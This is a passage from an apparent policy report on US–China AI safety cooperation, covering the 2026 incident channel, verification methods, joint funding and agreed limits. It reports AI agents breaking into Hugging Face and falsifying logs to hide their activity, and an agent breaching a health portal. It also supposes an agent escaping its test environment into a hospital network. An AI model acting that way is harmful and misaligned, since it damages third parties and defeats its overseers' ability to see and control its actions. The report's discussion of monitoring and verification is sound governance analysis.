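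The scientists at the Venice meeting called AI safety a "global public good", and the phrase may also have influenced later work. In 2025 Kayla Blomquist, Elisabeth Siegel and colleagues published a study titled *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which Casper and Mindermann cite when they explain areas of mutual interest. But economists have long used the term for other problems, so the study may not have drawn on the Venice meeting at all.

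The dialogues may have had more effect through the people who attend them. Three of their four founders were on the committee for the first Singapore Consensus, and the fourth, Andrew Yao, joined for the second. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues, contributed to both editions. These relationships presumably made it easier to organise a larger meeting with Chinese participants, although the Singapore government had its own reasons to hold one and could have invited the same people without the dialogues.

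### Trust and shared vocabulary

Organisers of such meetings often defend them by citing benefits that a list of joint projects would miss. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an essay by IMDA officials on an OECD website, argues that the Consensus gives countries a common language and a shared research roadmap. Smaller states, such as those of Southeast Asia, could then align their own research and rules with it. Meetings may also build trust. A scientist who knows colleagues in a rival country can ask them whether an alarming claim is true, or find a partner quickly when money for a joint project becomes available. Such contacts would matter most in a crisis and might leave no public trace until then.

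Sceptics can answer that these benefits cannot be distinguished from mere talk. Participants might return and sign a second edition because they had come to trust one another, or only because they found the first meeting interesting or good for their careers. If every outcome short of a joint project counts as evidence of trust, no meeting could be judged a failure.

The argument about vocabulary is easier to test. Both editions contain a glossary that defines terms such as validation and control, but the writers say the definitions only explain their own usage and are not recommendations to others. A common language would exist if, for example, a Chinese standard and an American testing guide adopted the same definition and cited the Consensus for it. The officials' essay predicts this kind of use but gives no example.

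The essay does describe some practical cooperation. Singapore ran a red-teaming challenge in which experts from Southeast Asia, China, India, Japan and South Korea tested how well AI models handled regional values and languages. The officials present this as part of Singapore's regional work and do not attribute it to the Consensus.

The strongest evidence that the meetings were useful is the Companion Report, joint guidance on AI agents that contributors published two months after the second meeting. Some contributors could have exchanged practices by email, but they probably would not have produced a joint text so soon without a host, a secretariat and a set date.

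Funding would be further evidence. At the May meeting, Teo (2026) welcomed "offers of funding" for research projects that scientists prioritise through the Consensus, and hoped that these projects would lead from dialogue to action (*Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). She did not name a funder, an amount or a project. If a funder now pays for joint research on a listed topic and says that the Consensus guided the choice, that would be a clear added effect, but an offer alone doesn't raise the grade of any area.

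Teo also mentioned a plan to connect the discussions with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN Development Programme, IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, a local research community, were working on it together. This could bring the priorities to governments that were not represented in the discussions. In the same speech she announced a scheme to accredit companies that test AI for others, which fits the 2026 edition's recommendations on outside testing. But Singapore already had testing programmes before the first edition, and Teo did not credit the Consensus with the scheme.

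A fellowship that the Singapore AI Safety Hub is running from 21 September to 4 December 2026 may provide a better test. Fellows do joint research with mentors from Oxford, Tsinghua and Fudan universities, among others. *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open*, the hub's call for applicants, offers each fellow 5,000 Singapore dollars a month plus housing and travel, and each project up to 30,000 US dollars' worth of computing. Three of the hub's staff contributed to the 2026 Consensus, so the fellowship has at least a personal connection to it. If a fellow and a mentor at Tsinghua who first met through the Singapore meetings publish an experiment on a listed topic, that joint output could be traced back to the meetings.

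## US–China government talks and the AI incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to establish an *incident channel*, a line by which one government can warn the other of a serious AI incident. Only governments can set up such a channel, though scientists can recommend one.

Related ideas had appeared in lists of proposed areas of cooperation since 2024, including incident monitoring in Seoul, emergency preparedness in Venice, and shared incident reporting in the Singapore Consensus. But China did not sign the Seoul text, and the agenda of the Bletchley Declaration, which both governments endorsed, does not include incident warnings. The proposals were also mostly for slower exchanges, such as shared incident reports that help developers learn from failures over months, whereas a warning has to arrive within hours.

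### From Geneva to the September summit

The US and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Fudan University in Shanghai traces the dialogue to the two presidents' meeting in San Francisco in November 2023, the same month as the Bletchley summit.

The two sides seem to have wanted different things from the talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risks. China gave supporting roles to its science and industry ministries, planning agency and internet regulator. It appeared to value the dialogue mainly as a way to steady relations, as it had valued earlier climate talks.

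No further rounds followed the May 2024 talks. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, wrote on 3 September 2026 in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that those talks were still the last official dialogue on AI between the two countries (Xiao, 2026). The presidents' November 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons did not restart the talks.

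When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed the agreement on 19 May. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower aim, quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). He said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. Such a protocol would help prevent misuse, but it would not set out what either government should do once something had gone wrong.

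By September, when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the Washington summit, Bessent was focused on creating the channel for warnings, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The officials were mainly there to discuss trade, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) lists AI as one subject of the consultations on economic and trade issues. Bessent said the proposed channel would cover out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors, according to Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

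### One agreement, two texts

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The American list is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese list is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The passages on AI are only a few sentences long, and the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American one.

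| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | To be established, for "SI incidents" | To be established, for "AI incidents" |
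| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Agency in charge | None named | None named |

The most visible difference is the name for the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, and the White House announced that both countries had agreed to use his term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and kept writing "AI" in its own text.

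Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human abilities. Under that definition, the American text would exclude every incident so far, including those that made a channel seem urgent. Trump uses the word for AI in general, so he probably did not intend to exclude them. Officials would still have to define the term in any working rules, because a government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could otherwise argue that the system was not a superintelligence.

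The other differences are smaller. Unlike "in November", "by November" would allow an earlier meeting. Both texts refer to the *next* exchange, which suggests that the two governments consider one to have already taken place, most likely the talks before the summit. Neither specifies whether the next exchange will be a session of specialists or a conversation between the presidents. The Korea Times took it to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen in November.

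The agreement on AI was one of eight results, which also included cooperation against drug trafficking and the arrival of two pandas at Zoo Atlanta. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Neither government has explained how that memorandum would relate to the AI channel, although an AI-driven intrusion into a military network could fall under both.

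### The November exchange

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York non-profit. He said the two countries were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). His wording suggests that the channel was not yet working more than six weeks after the summit.

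Bessent also expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but AFP quoted the same sentence in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The remark matters because evaluation methods are on nearly every list of proposed areas, and until then there had been no reported joint work on them by the two governments. Bessent's expectation alone is a restatement (level 1), while an actual exchange would be a first meeting on the subject (level 2).

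Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The meeting lasted about an hour, according to Ng's (2026) *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump. Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026). According to China's account of the talks, both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI. The US government had not yet published an account when Bloomberg described the meeting in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

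The presidents' conversation may count as the November exchange, but nothing public suggests that they compared testing methods or worked out how the channel would run. A news search on 4 December 2026 found no reports of a separate meeting of officials or specialists on AI, or of the channel operating. The search could have missed a meeting in late November, and the two governments may prefer not to publicize the channel.

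The two governments were more open about trade. The Board of Trade, a joint body that the presidents chartered in May and put into operation in September, first met by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting within a week. Ng also reports that the board planned a first meeting of its agriculture working group. The AI dialogue has no comparable public record of a date, participants or working groups.

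The two governments are at level 2 on warning each other of AI incidents, because Bessent and Chinese officials discussed the channel in September. The agreement does not raise the grade to level 3, which requires a working communication line.

### What the channel still lacks

VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, asked several analysts what the channel would involve. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, because it can only warn the other about incidents it knows of. The governments would then have to agree when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff for the work. Whether the channel survived periods of tension would depend on how they protected sensitive information.

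| Requirement | What it is for | Public evidence by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic reporting duties | A government learns of an incident at one of its companies | No official statement links any reporting duty to the channel |
| Threshold for notification | Both sides know which incidents call for a warning | "Serious incidents", without a definition |
| Named contacts | A warning reaches someone who can act on it | None |
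| Technical staff | Someone can judge and check what the warning contains | None assigned |
| Protection of sensitive information | Neither side has to fear that its warnings will be used against it | No rules announced |

Some of what the channel needs may exist already. Companies may have to report certain incidents under other laws, and Triolo suggested that existing AI safety bodies could supply the staff. The American institute, CAISI, has suitable testers. But just before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

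The threshold for sending a warning may be the hardest point to agree on. Triolo thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. Governments would send early and frequent warnings under Triolo's trigger, some about trivial intrusions, but few under Chan's, and some of those would come after the damage.

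Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The two need different handling because a government may hesitate to report an accident, which means admitting a failure at one of its own companies, but would find it easier to report an attack by a criminal group and ask for help against a common enemy. Sisson thought both leaders should hear quickly about any incident involving nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, so the channel would also need a rule for when officials pass a warning up to them.

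The Treasury has publicly represented the United States in the talks, whereas the National Security Council and the State Department led them in 2024. The Treasury's negotiators know their Chinese counterparts from the trade talks, which probably helped them reach an agreement quickly, but they would not be an obvious choice to take an after-hours call about a rogue AI agent.

### If an agent entered a Chinese hospital's network

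An example helps show why each of these parts is needed. Suppose an American company is testing an agent's hacking skills, and the agent leaves the test environment, gets into the computers of a hospital in Chengdu, and copies some files.

The company first has to notice the intrusion. In July 2026, during a test, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to VOA, the agents falsified logs to try to hide their activity. If the Chengdu agent did the same, the hospital might find the intrusion before the company did. Once the company knows, it might prefer to investigate quietly unless a reporting duty obliges it to tell the US government.

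The US government then has to decide whether to warn China. Triolo's trigger would require an immediate warning, because the agent had entered a system without permission. Chan's would allow the government to wait, because nobody had been hurt and the hospital was still open. Meanwhile, Chinese investigators might trace the intrusion to American IP addresses and conclude that an intelligence agency was behind it.

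The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how one government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway" if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country. A phone call alone would not be enough, since a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident.

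The warning would be more credible if Chinese technicians could check parts of it. The Americans could give the addresses the agent was using, the time it first got in, and the name of a second compromised machine that the hospital had not yet found. They could also announce when the company would shut the agent down, so that the hospital could watch the traffic stop. Exchanging these details would require an engineer at each end of the line. They would not prove that the intrusion was an accident, but they would limit the damage and make a sustained attack less likely.

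The company's account of what the agent did would show Chinese experts how capable the model was, and the hospital's questions could reveal weaknesses in its network. Officials might therefore agree in advance that recipients would use such details only to contain the incident. Neither side could check that the other kept this promise, so each would probably send the minimum.

If the hospital discovered the intrusion first, China would need to use the same line to ask the Americans what was happening. Bessent has described the channel only as a way to send warnings. A procedure for answering questions within a set time might prevent more misunderstandings, because the country under attack is often the first to know that something is wrong.

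Australia has already reported a similar incident, saying that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia and the United States are close allies, so Australian officials had little reason to suspect an American attack.

### What produced the agreement

One explanation is that years of lists of proposed cooperation made an incident channel seem less strange to officials who had long heard such ideas. By 2026, scientists from both countries had repeatedly discussed incident reporting and emergency plans, and Bessent's phrase about testing models before release could have come from almost any of the lists. Policy researchers had also directly proposed government action. The Brookings article published after the May summit notes that its writers had earlier urged such a step, but it does not claim that officials followed their advice.

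There is no direct evidence that the negotiators used a list of proposed areas for cooperation. The two governments' passages on AI do not mention the Bletchley Declaration or any of the scientists' documents, and news accounts of the talks do not credit any of them. This is only weak evidence that the documents had no influence, since governments rarely name their sources in a fact sheet.

The other explanation is that the incidents of mid-2026 and summit politics produced the agreement. The order of events supports only part of it. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold a dialogue, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot have caused the dialogue. The idea of a channel also predates the May summit, before which Fudan University described a hope of using the presidents' meeting to set up a formal communication mechanism on AI.

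The incidents more plausibly changed the channel's purpose. In May, Bessent spoke of keeping models away from non-state actors. By September, he was also speaking of out-of-control agents, which were the problem in July. Xiao's article, published three weeks before the Washington summit, also cited the growing number of incidents as a reason the long gap in official talks was remarkable.

Summit politics explains the timing better than either the lists or the incidents. The presidents met in May, September and November 2026 and expected to meet again in December. They presumably wanted results to announce each time, and an exchange of views is easy to agree to. Observers disagree about why Washington agreed to the talks. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed that the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.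 Chan instead thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve them. The short text that resulted is consistent with either explanation.

Politics also limited what the two sides could agree on. Trump does not want to share the American lead in AI with China, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting his government tightened restrictions on access to advanced chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

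On this evidence, the lists probably had little added effect on the channel. They may have made the idea familiar, but the presidents would very likely have agreed to some kind of AI dialogue without them, as Xi and Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, did in 2023, only weeks after the first lists appeared. The lists could matter more in the next stage, when officials have to define an incident and decide what a warning should contain, because the presidents' agreement contains no guidance on either question.

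## Listed areas with little or no joint work

A government that joins an incident channel can still decide what to report. Some other proposals are more demanding because a country would have to let a rival check what its data centres are doing, fund research jointly with it, or accept a limit on its own models.

Joint output is hard to find in four areas that recur in the lists. A single paper or grant is easy to miss, so "little joint work" is only a hypothesis, and one good counterexample with partners in both the United States and China would change that area's grade. The table gives the highest level for which each area had public evidence by early December 2026.

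| Area | Allied countries | US and Chinese scientists | US and Chinese governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | 3 (researchers) | 2 | 0 |
| Jointly funded safety research | At least 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agreed limits on dangerous capabilities | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Secure shared infrastructure for evaluations | At least 1 | 2 | 0 |

### What inspectors would have to check

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Venice, 2024) calls for methods that let a state check a developer's test results and confirm that promised safeguards are in place. States might later use such methods on each other, for example to check declarations of large training runs. The statement also calls for international teams to develop the methods and try to break them.

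*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that the work a country declares took place as described and followed the rules, and that the country is doing no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, so these checks would not apply to smaller users.

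Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use outside devices, which either intercept the data that chips exchange or measure physical signals such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. States could start on these three with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat. Governments could probably evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

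### Measuring a chip's current

A chip draws current differently when it trains a model than when it answers users' questions, so the current gives some indication of what the chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether an inspector could use this to catch an operator who declares one kind of work and does another. Kimpson attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, ran a small language model, or trained one.

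Earlier detectors learned from labelled examples of training. Kimpson cites two 2026 studies in which such detectors reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but one detector caught only 43% of training that was disguised in a way it had not seen before. Kimpson's own detector learned only from recordings of permitted work and flags anything that looks different, so inspectors do not have to guess how someone might cheat.

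It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes in which the operator alternated declared work with hidden training, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The simulated operator did not adapt its disguises to the detector, though a real one probably would. The method also depends on good recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time in the test, an error inspectors would notice at once. But if an operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making the recordings, the monitor can later miss hidden training with no sign of a problem.

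The experiment was also far smaller than the projects Baker and colleagues have in mind. One false alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but at that rate, inspectors monitoring 10,000 chips separately would get about 1,100 false alarms an hour (10,000 divided by 8.8). They would have to combine signals from many chips before acting on any of them.

Arms inspectors have used physical measurements in a similar way. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how experts built a detector that told the two missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off. That measurement was enough to determine whether the treaty banned a missile. Inspectors can tell from a chip's electrical current that it is training something,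 but not what the finished model will be able to do, so they would still have to test the model.

### Checking records without seeing the model

Inspectors could also check an operator's records of what went into and out of a data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for this. The whole procedure would work as follows:

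1. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world passes through the device.
2. The device rewrites parts of each message where the operator could hide a signal. It then computes a *hash* of the content, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data.
3. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
4. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a sealed computing facility.
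5. The facility checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation and reports whether the operator's account was accurate.

The inspectors can check a random sample of the records instead of all of them. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For example, if one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks have about a 96% chance of finding a false one, however many records there are.

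A sealed facility could also confirm a test result without revealing the model. The developer would load the model, and the facility would check the model's hash against one recorded earlier, run the inspectors' test, and release only the score. But computations are difficult to repeat exactly. A model can give slightly different outputs from the same input even when nobody is cheating, and a dishonest operator could hide information in those differences.

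Neither side has to trust the other's processors to use the device. A passive splitter divides the light in the optical fibre, so the operator can read the same hashes that the inspectors receive and confirm that no secrets are leaking. This could matter to China because its officials might not trust a verification mechanism built into American chips. According to Fudan University, American export conditions have increased concern in China about tampering and hidden back doors in those chips.

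Cankaya and colleagues have published a design but not a working device. They estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of hidden training out of the building, but only if guards or sensors ensure there is no other way out. It would not directly stop the training.

Researchers disagree about how much this immaturity matters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies the mechanisms that treaties would need most, such as on-chip meters that count computations, as still in research and development. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful because they think physical inspections of data centres can often replace technology that does not exist yet. Such inspections would require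 governments to admit inspectors from rival countries.

### Who does the research, and who pays

Nearly all the verification research described here comes from Western institutions:

- Baker and colleagues work at RAND (an American research organisation), the University of Bristol and an American non-profit.
- Cankaya works with MATS, a research programme, and the Oxford Hardware AI Governance Lab, and one co-writer is at RWTH Aachen University in Germany.
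- Kimpson works at the University of Melbourne and also with MATS, and used a chip hosted by the company Amodo Design.

None of the three papers lists a Chinese institution. A search of one preprint server also found no verification paper with authors in both the United States and China, though a single search could easily have missed one.

Some of the money comes from the British government, whose research agency ARIA commissioned a 2025 report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, according to the bibliography of *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). These devices would check whether AI chips comply with agreed rules. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the US government start its own verification project, give Nvidia a defence contract to speed up the hardware, and consider working with Britain's Safeguarded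 AI programme. Such a project would bring allies together but leave China to develop its own methods.

Researchers in allied countries are at level 3, because Cankaya and colleagues produced a technical design together. No organisation is known to be using a jointly developed mechanism, so they do not reach level 4 (outside use). Cankaya and colleagues' paper builds on Baker and colleagues' division of the problem, but this does not count as outside use, because almost every cited paper would then reach level 4.

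China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* is a possible counterexample. According to the article, joint research on AI governance has continued and even intensified while the two governments have not coordinated on regulation, standards or enforcement. One of its examples is a meeting at Fudan University on 10 March 2026, where researchers from the Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars compared their countries' rules for advanced AI and discussed international coordination. The meeting was about policy, and the article does not connect it with any technical work on verification.

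The 2026 Singapore meeting provides better evidence. James Petrie, first author of the ARIA-commissioned report, contributed to the Singapore Consensus alongside people from Tsinghua University, Huawei and a Chinese state institute. Casper and Mindermann's priorities for every type of risk include hardware that lets companies or states prove they are keeping commitments. The two editions of the Consensus only restate the topic, but they reach level 2 because scientists from both countries also discussed the draft in person.

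The two governments are at level 0. According to Geopolitechs, their 2024 talks in Geneva led to no specific cooperation project. The AI passages in the texts they published in September 2026 do not mention verification.

A first joint project could be small. Kimpson has published the recordings, so a Chinese laboratory could first test its own detector on them. Then a laboratory in each country could record its own chips and challenge the other to find a hidden training run. This would be the joint stress-testing that the Venice signatories wanted, without anyone needing access to a working data centre. The United States and the Soviet Union collaborated in a similar way on methods for verifying nuclear agreements in the Joint Verification Experiment. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* presents Cold War verification work as instructive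 for Washington and Beijing, though not as an exact parallel.

The lists probably did not cause much of the existing research. Kimpson traces the need for such methods to work Yonadav Shavit published in 2023, before the scientists met in Venice in September 2024. Their statement did not start the field, though it may have helped later researchers find money or readers.

### A fund open to rivals

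Verification research needs money that neither side controls, because each government could easily distrust a method paid for entirely by the other. The Venice signatories therefore proposed a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds. Governments, philanthropists and companies would contribute, and researchers around the world would do the work.

Under the proposal, the funds would grow to "a significant fraction" of all spending on AI research and development. The statement gives no percentage, but even 1% would be $1 billion for every $100 billion spent.

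An American and a Chinese funder could support a first joint project by publishing one call for proposals, judging the applications together and each paying the researchers in its own country. This would not need a new institution or a transfer of money between rivals. The call would have to name a topic from the lists and accept only teams with members in both countries.

The two governments have a legal basis for joint science in their Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement, which has supported joint research projects since they first signed it in 1979. They renewed it in a narrower form in late 2024, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), which describes cooperation as increasingly limited to non-sensitive research. A study of how to test chatbots in several languages might qualify, but work on monitoring advanced chips probably would not.

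The documents that call for a fund for joint US–China teams have not led to one. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus calls for more public and private investment but does not name a joint fund. Teo's call for offers of funding at the May meeting did not name a funder. The Paris Peace Forum (2026), an international non-profit, published a white paper on the narrower subject of AI misuse in cyberspace. The foreword raises the question of who pays for public-interest research that anticipates such misuse, and concludes that current arrangements are inadequate.

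The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship, which has mentors from Tsinghua, comes closest to a joint fund, but it takes applications from individuals rather than from teams in two countries. If its projects succeed, they could still show larger funders that such an arrangement works.

US and Chinese scientists therefore remain at level 1, because later calls for funding have restated the idea. This grade is provisional because it is based on these documents, not on a survey of funders' eligibility rules. Allies have gone at least as far, but the US government's list of research funding at the Network's launch does not show whether countries pooled money or chose projects together.

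Rivals have funded expensive science together before. Bucknall and colleagues mention ITER, an experimental fusion reactor whose costs are shared by several competing powers. ITER is nine years behind schedule. A safety fund could start with small grants and avoid similar delays, because its projects would not all depend on one huge machine.

### Limits set alone and limits agreed together

An agreed limit exists when two or more parties accept the same threshold for the same capability, measure it in the same way and promise to act when a model reaches it. Several lists call for such limits. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the IDAIS scientists proposed red lines in Beijing in 2024 against AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power or deceive their creators. In Venice they added *early-warning thresholds*, levels of capability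 that show a model may be approaching a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, but once it passed the threshold, states could require independent experts to approve the developer's safety case, a detailed argument that the system is safe, before further training or release.

Companies in both countries have set themselves similar rules. In Seoul in 2024, companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and Bucknall and colleagues count 13 more developers that committed to do so by the Paris summit. That same year, 17 Chinese companies signed the first batch of a separate set of safety commitments, released by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

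Similar company rules are not a joint limit, because a company that sets its own threshold can also change it. Casper and Mindermann report that some companies have revised their frameworks after a model crossed an earlier threshold or a new regulation took effect. A treaty limit would mean little if one party could change it alone.

Two thresholds with the same wording can also mean different things. Suppose an American and a Chinese company both promise to stop if a model gives beginners "substantial help" in making a biological weapon. One company tests for this by asking the model exam questions, and the other by watching volunteers carry out harmless laboratory tasks with the model's help. A model could pass one test and fail the other. Even on the same test, different instructions can change a model's score, as the Network's pilot showed.

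The best-known agreement between China and the United States is the November 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, counts it as constructive progress. It limits how AI is used but does not stop either country from building any AI model, however capable.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a proposal by researchers for what a real limit might look like, and neither the United States nor China has signed it. Under the draft, each country would run its own effort to check whether others were complying. Each would also promise not to interfere with the other's satellites and other means of observation, a promise taken from old arms treaties.

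A shared early-warning threshold would be a more realistic first project than a ban. Two institutes could choose one capability, write one test and agree on the score that should trigger more testing. Each could then test its own country's models and keep the scores private. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a sweeping US–China framework "unrealistic" and recommends similarly narrow steps, including technical exchanges on evaluation and a dialogue on terminology.

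Scientists from the two countries are at level 2 because they returned to the red lines at their 2025 meeting in Shanghai. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* reports that Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the founders of IDAIS, said many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as references when making policy. But he named no policy, and a statement that informs one country's rules does not create a shared limit.

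Allied countries are also at level 2. After the Seoul commitments, the British institute hosted an international conference on company safety frameworks. The ministers in Seoul hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready before the Paris summit, but no common threshold is known to have followed.

### Evaluations that neither side can spy on

An outside evaluator who receives a full copy of a model could steal it, and a developer who sees the test questions could train the model to pass. Secure evaluation infrastructure would prevent both. Ideally, the evaluator could not read the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the developer could not learn exactly which tests the evaluator ran, which Casper and Mindermann call *double-blindness*.

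The Network's pilot used two shared tools for running tests, Inspect from the British institute and Moonshot from Singapore. Bucknall and colleagues point out that neither resulted from international cooperation. Each country built its own and then let others use it. The tools made the institutes' work more compatible, but sharing them does not protect a secret model from its evaluator.

Bucknall and colleagues also discuss a shared computing cluster for safety research, with built-in verification features that would let each partner see what the others were running. Several countries would share the cost, as they do for the International Space Station. But partners could misuse the computing power or plant hidden weaknesses in the system, so rivals would probably want to start with something smaller.

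A Chinese institute and an American one could begin with a model that anyone can download and a test that contains nothing dangerous, so that a leak would do no harm. The Chinese institute would supply the model in sealed form, and the American one would supply sealed questions. After the system had produced a score, both sides would open their files, repeat the test in the normal way and see whether the results matched. They would learn whether the seals worked before trusting the system with a valuable model.

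No such trial is known. US and Chinese scientists reach level 2 because they discussed the draft of the Singapore Consensus, which has a section on this infrastructure. Allied governments are at level 1 or higher because the Seoul statement of intent named shared technical resources and the institutes have since used each other's tools. A jointly built secure system would raise them to level 3.

### Work that nobody announces

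The grades count only public evidence, and governments have good reasons to keep work on AI verification secret. A low grade may therefore reflect secrecy rather than a lack of cooperation. Some historical evidence supports this possibility. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Officials can pass on such knowledge in a few conversations, without a joint laboratory or published paper.

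Parts of AI verification are also hard to discuss openly. Baker and colleagues left whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work out of their table of research challenges, partly because their research was unclassified. Governments may know more about these subjects than has been published.

But confidential work normally leaves traces. Officials travel, ministries summarise meetings in a sentence or two, and agencies sign contracts or request money. Equipment that crosses a border may need an export licence. Researchers often publish the harmless parts of a project, and former participants talk about it years later.

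Some confidential talks between Americans and Chinese are publicly known, though the conversations themselves stayed private. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of an off-the-record meeting in Beijing, and the organisers published both the agreed text and the delegates' names. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, people who had travelled to discuss loss of control over AI described what each of them had contributed.

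Finding no evidence of a joint project means more if a project would probably have left a trace that someone would find. If the probability of such a trace is *t*, an empty search multiplies the odds that a project exists by (1 − *t*). Suppose the chance that a joint project exists starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If academics would leave a findable trace 90% of the time, an empty search lowers the chance to about 2%. If a secret government project would leave one only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 15%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an empty search is weaker evidence about governments than about academics. Searching hastily also lowers *t*, so an empty result from a hasty search should count for less.

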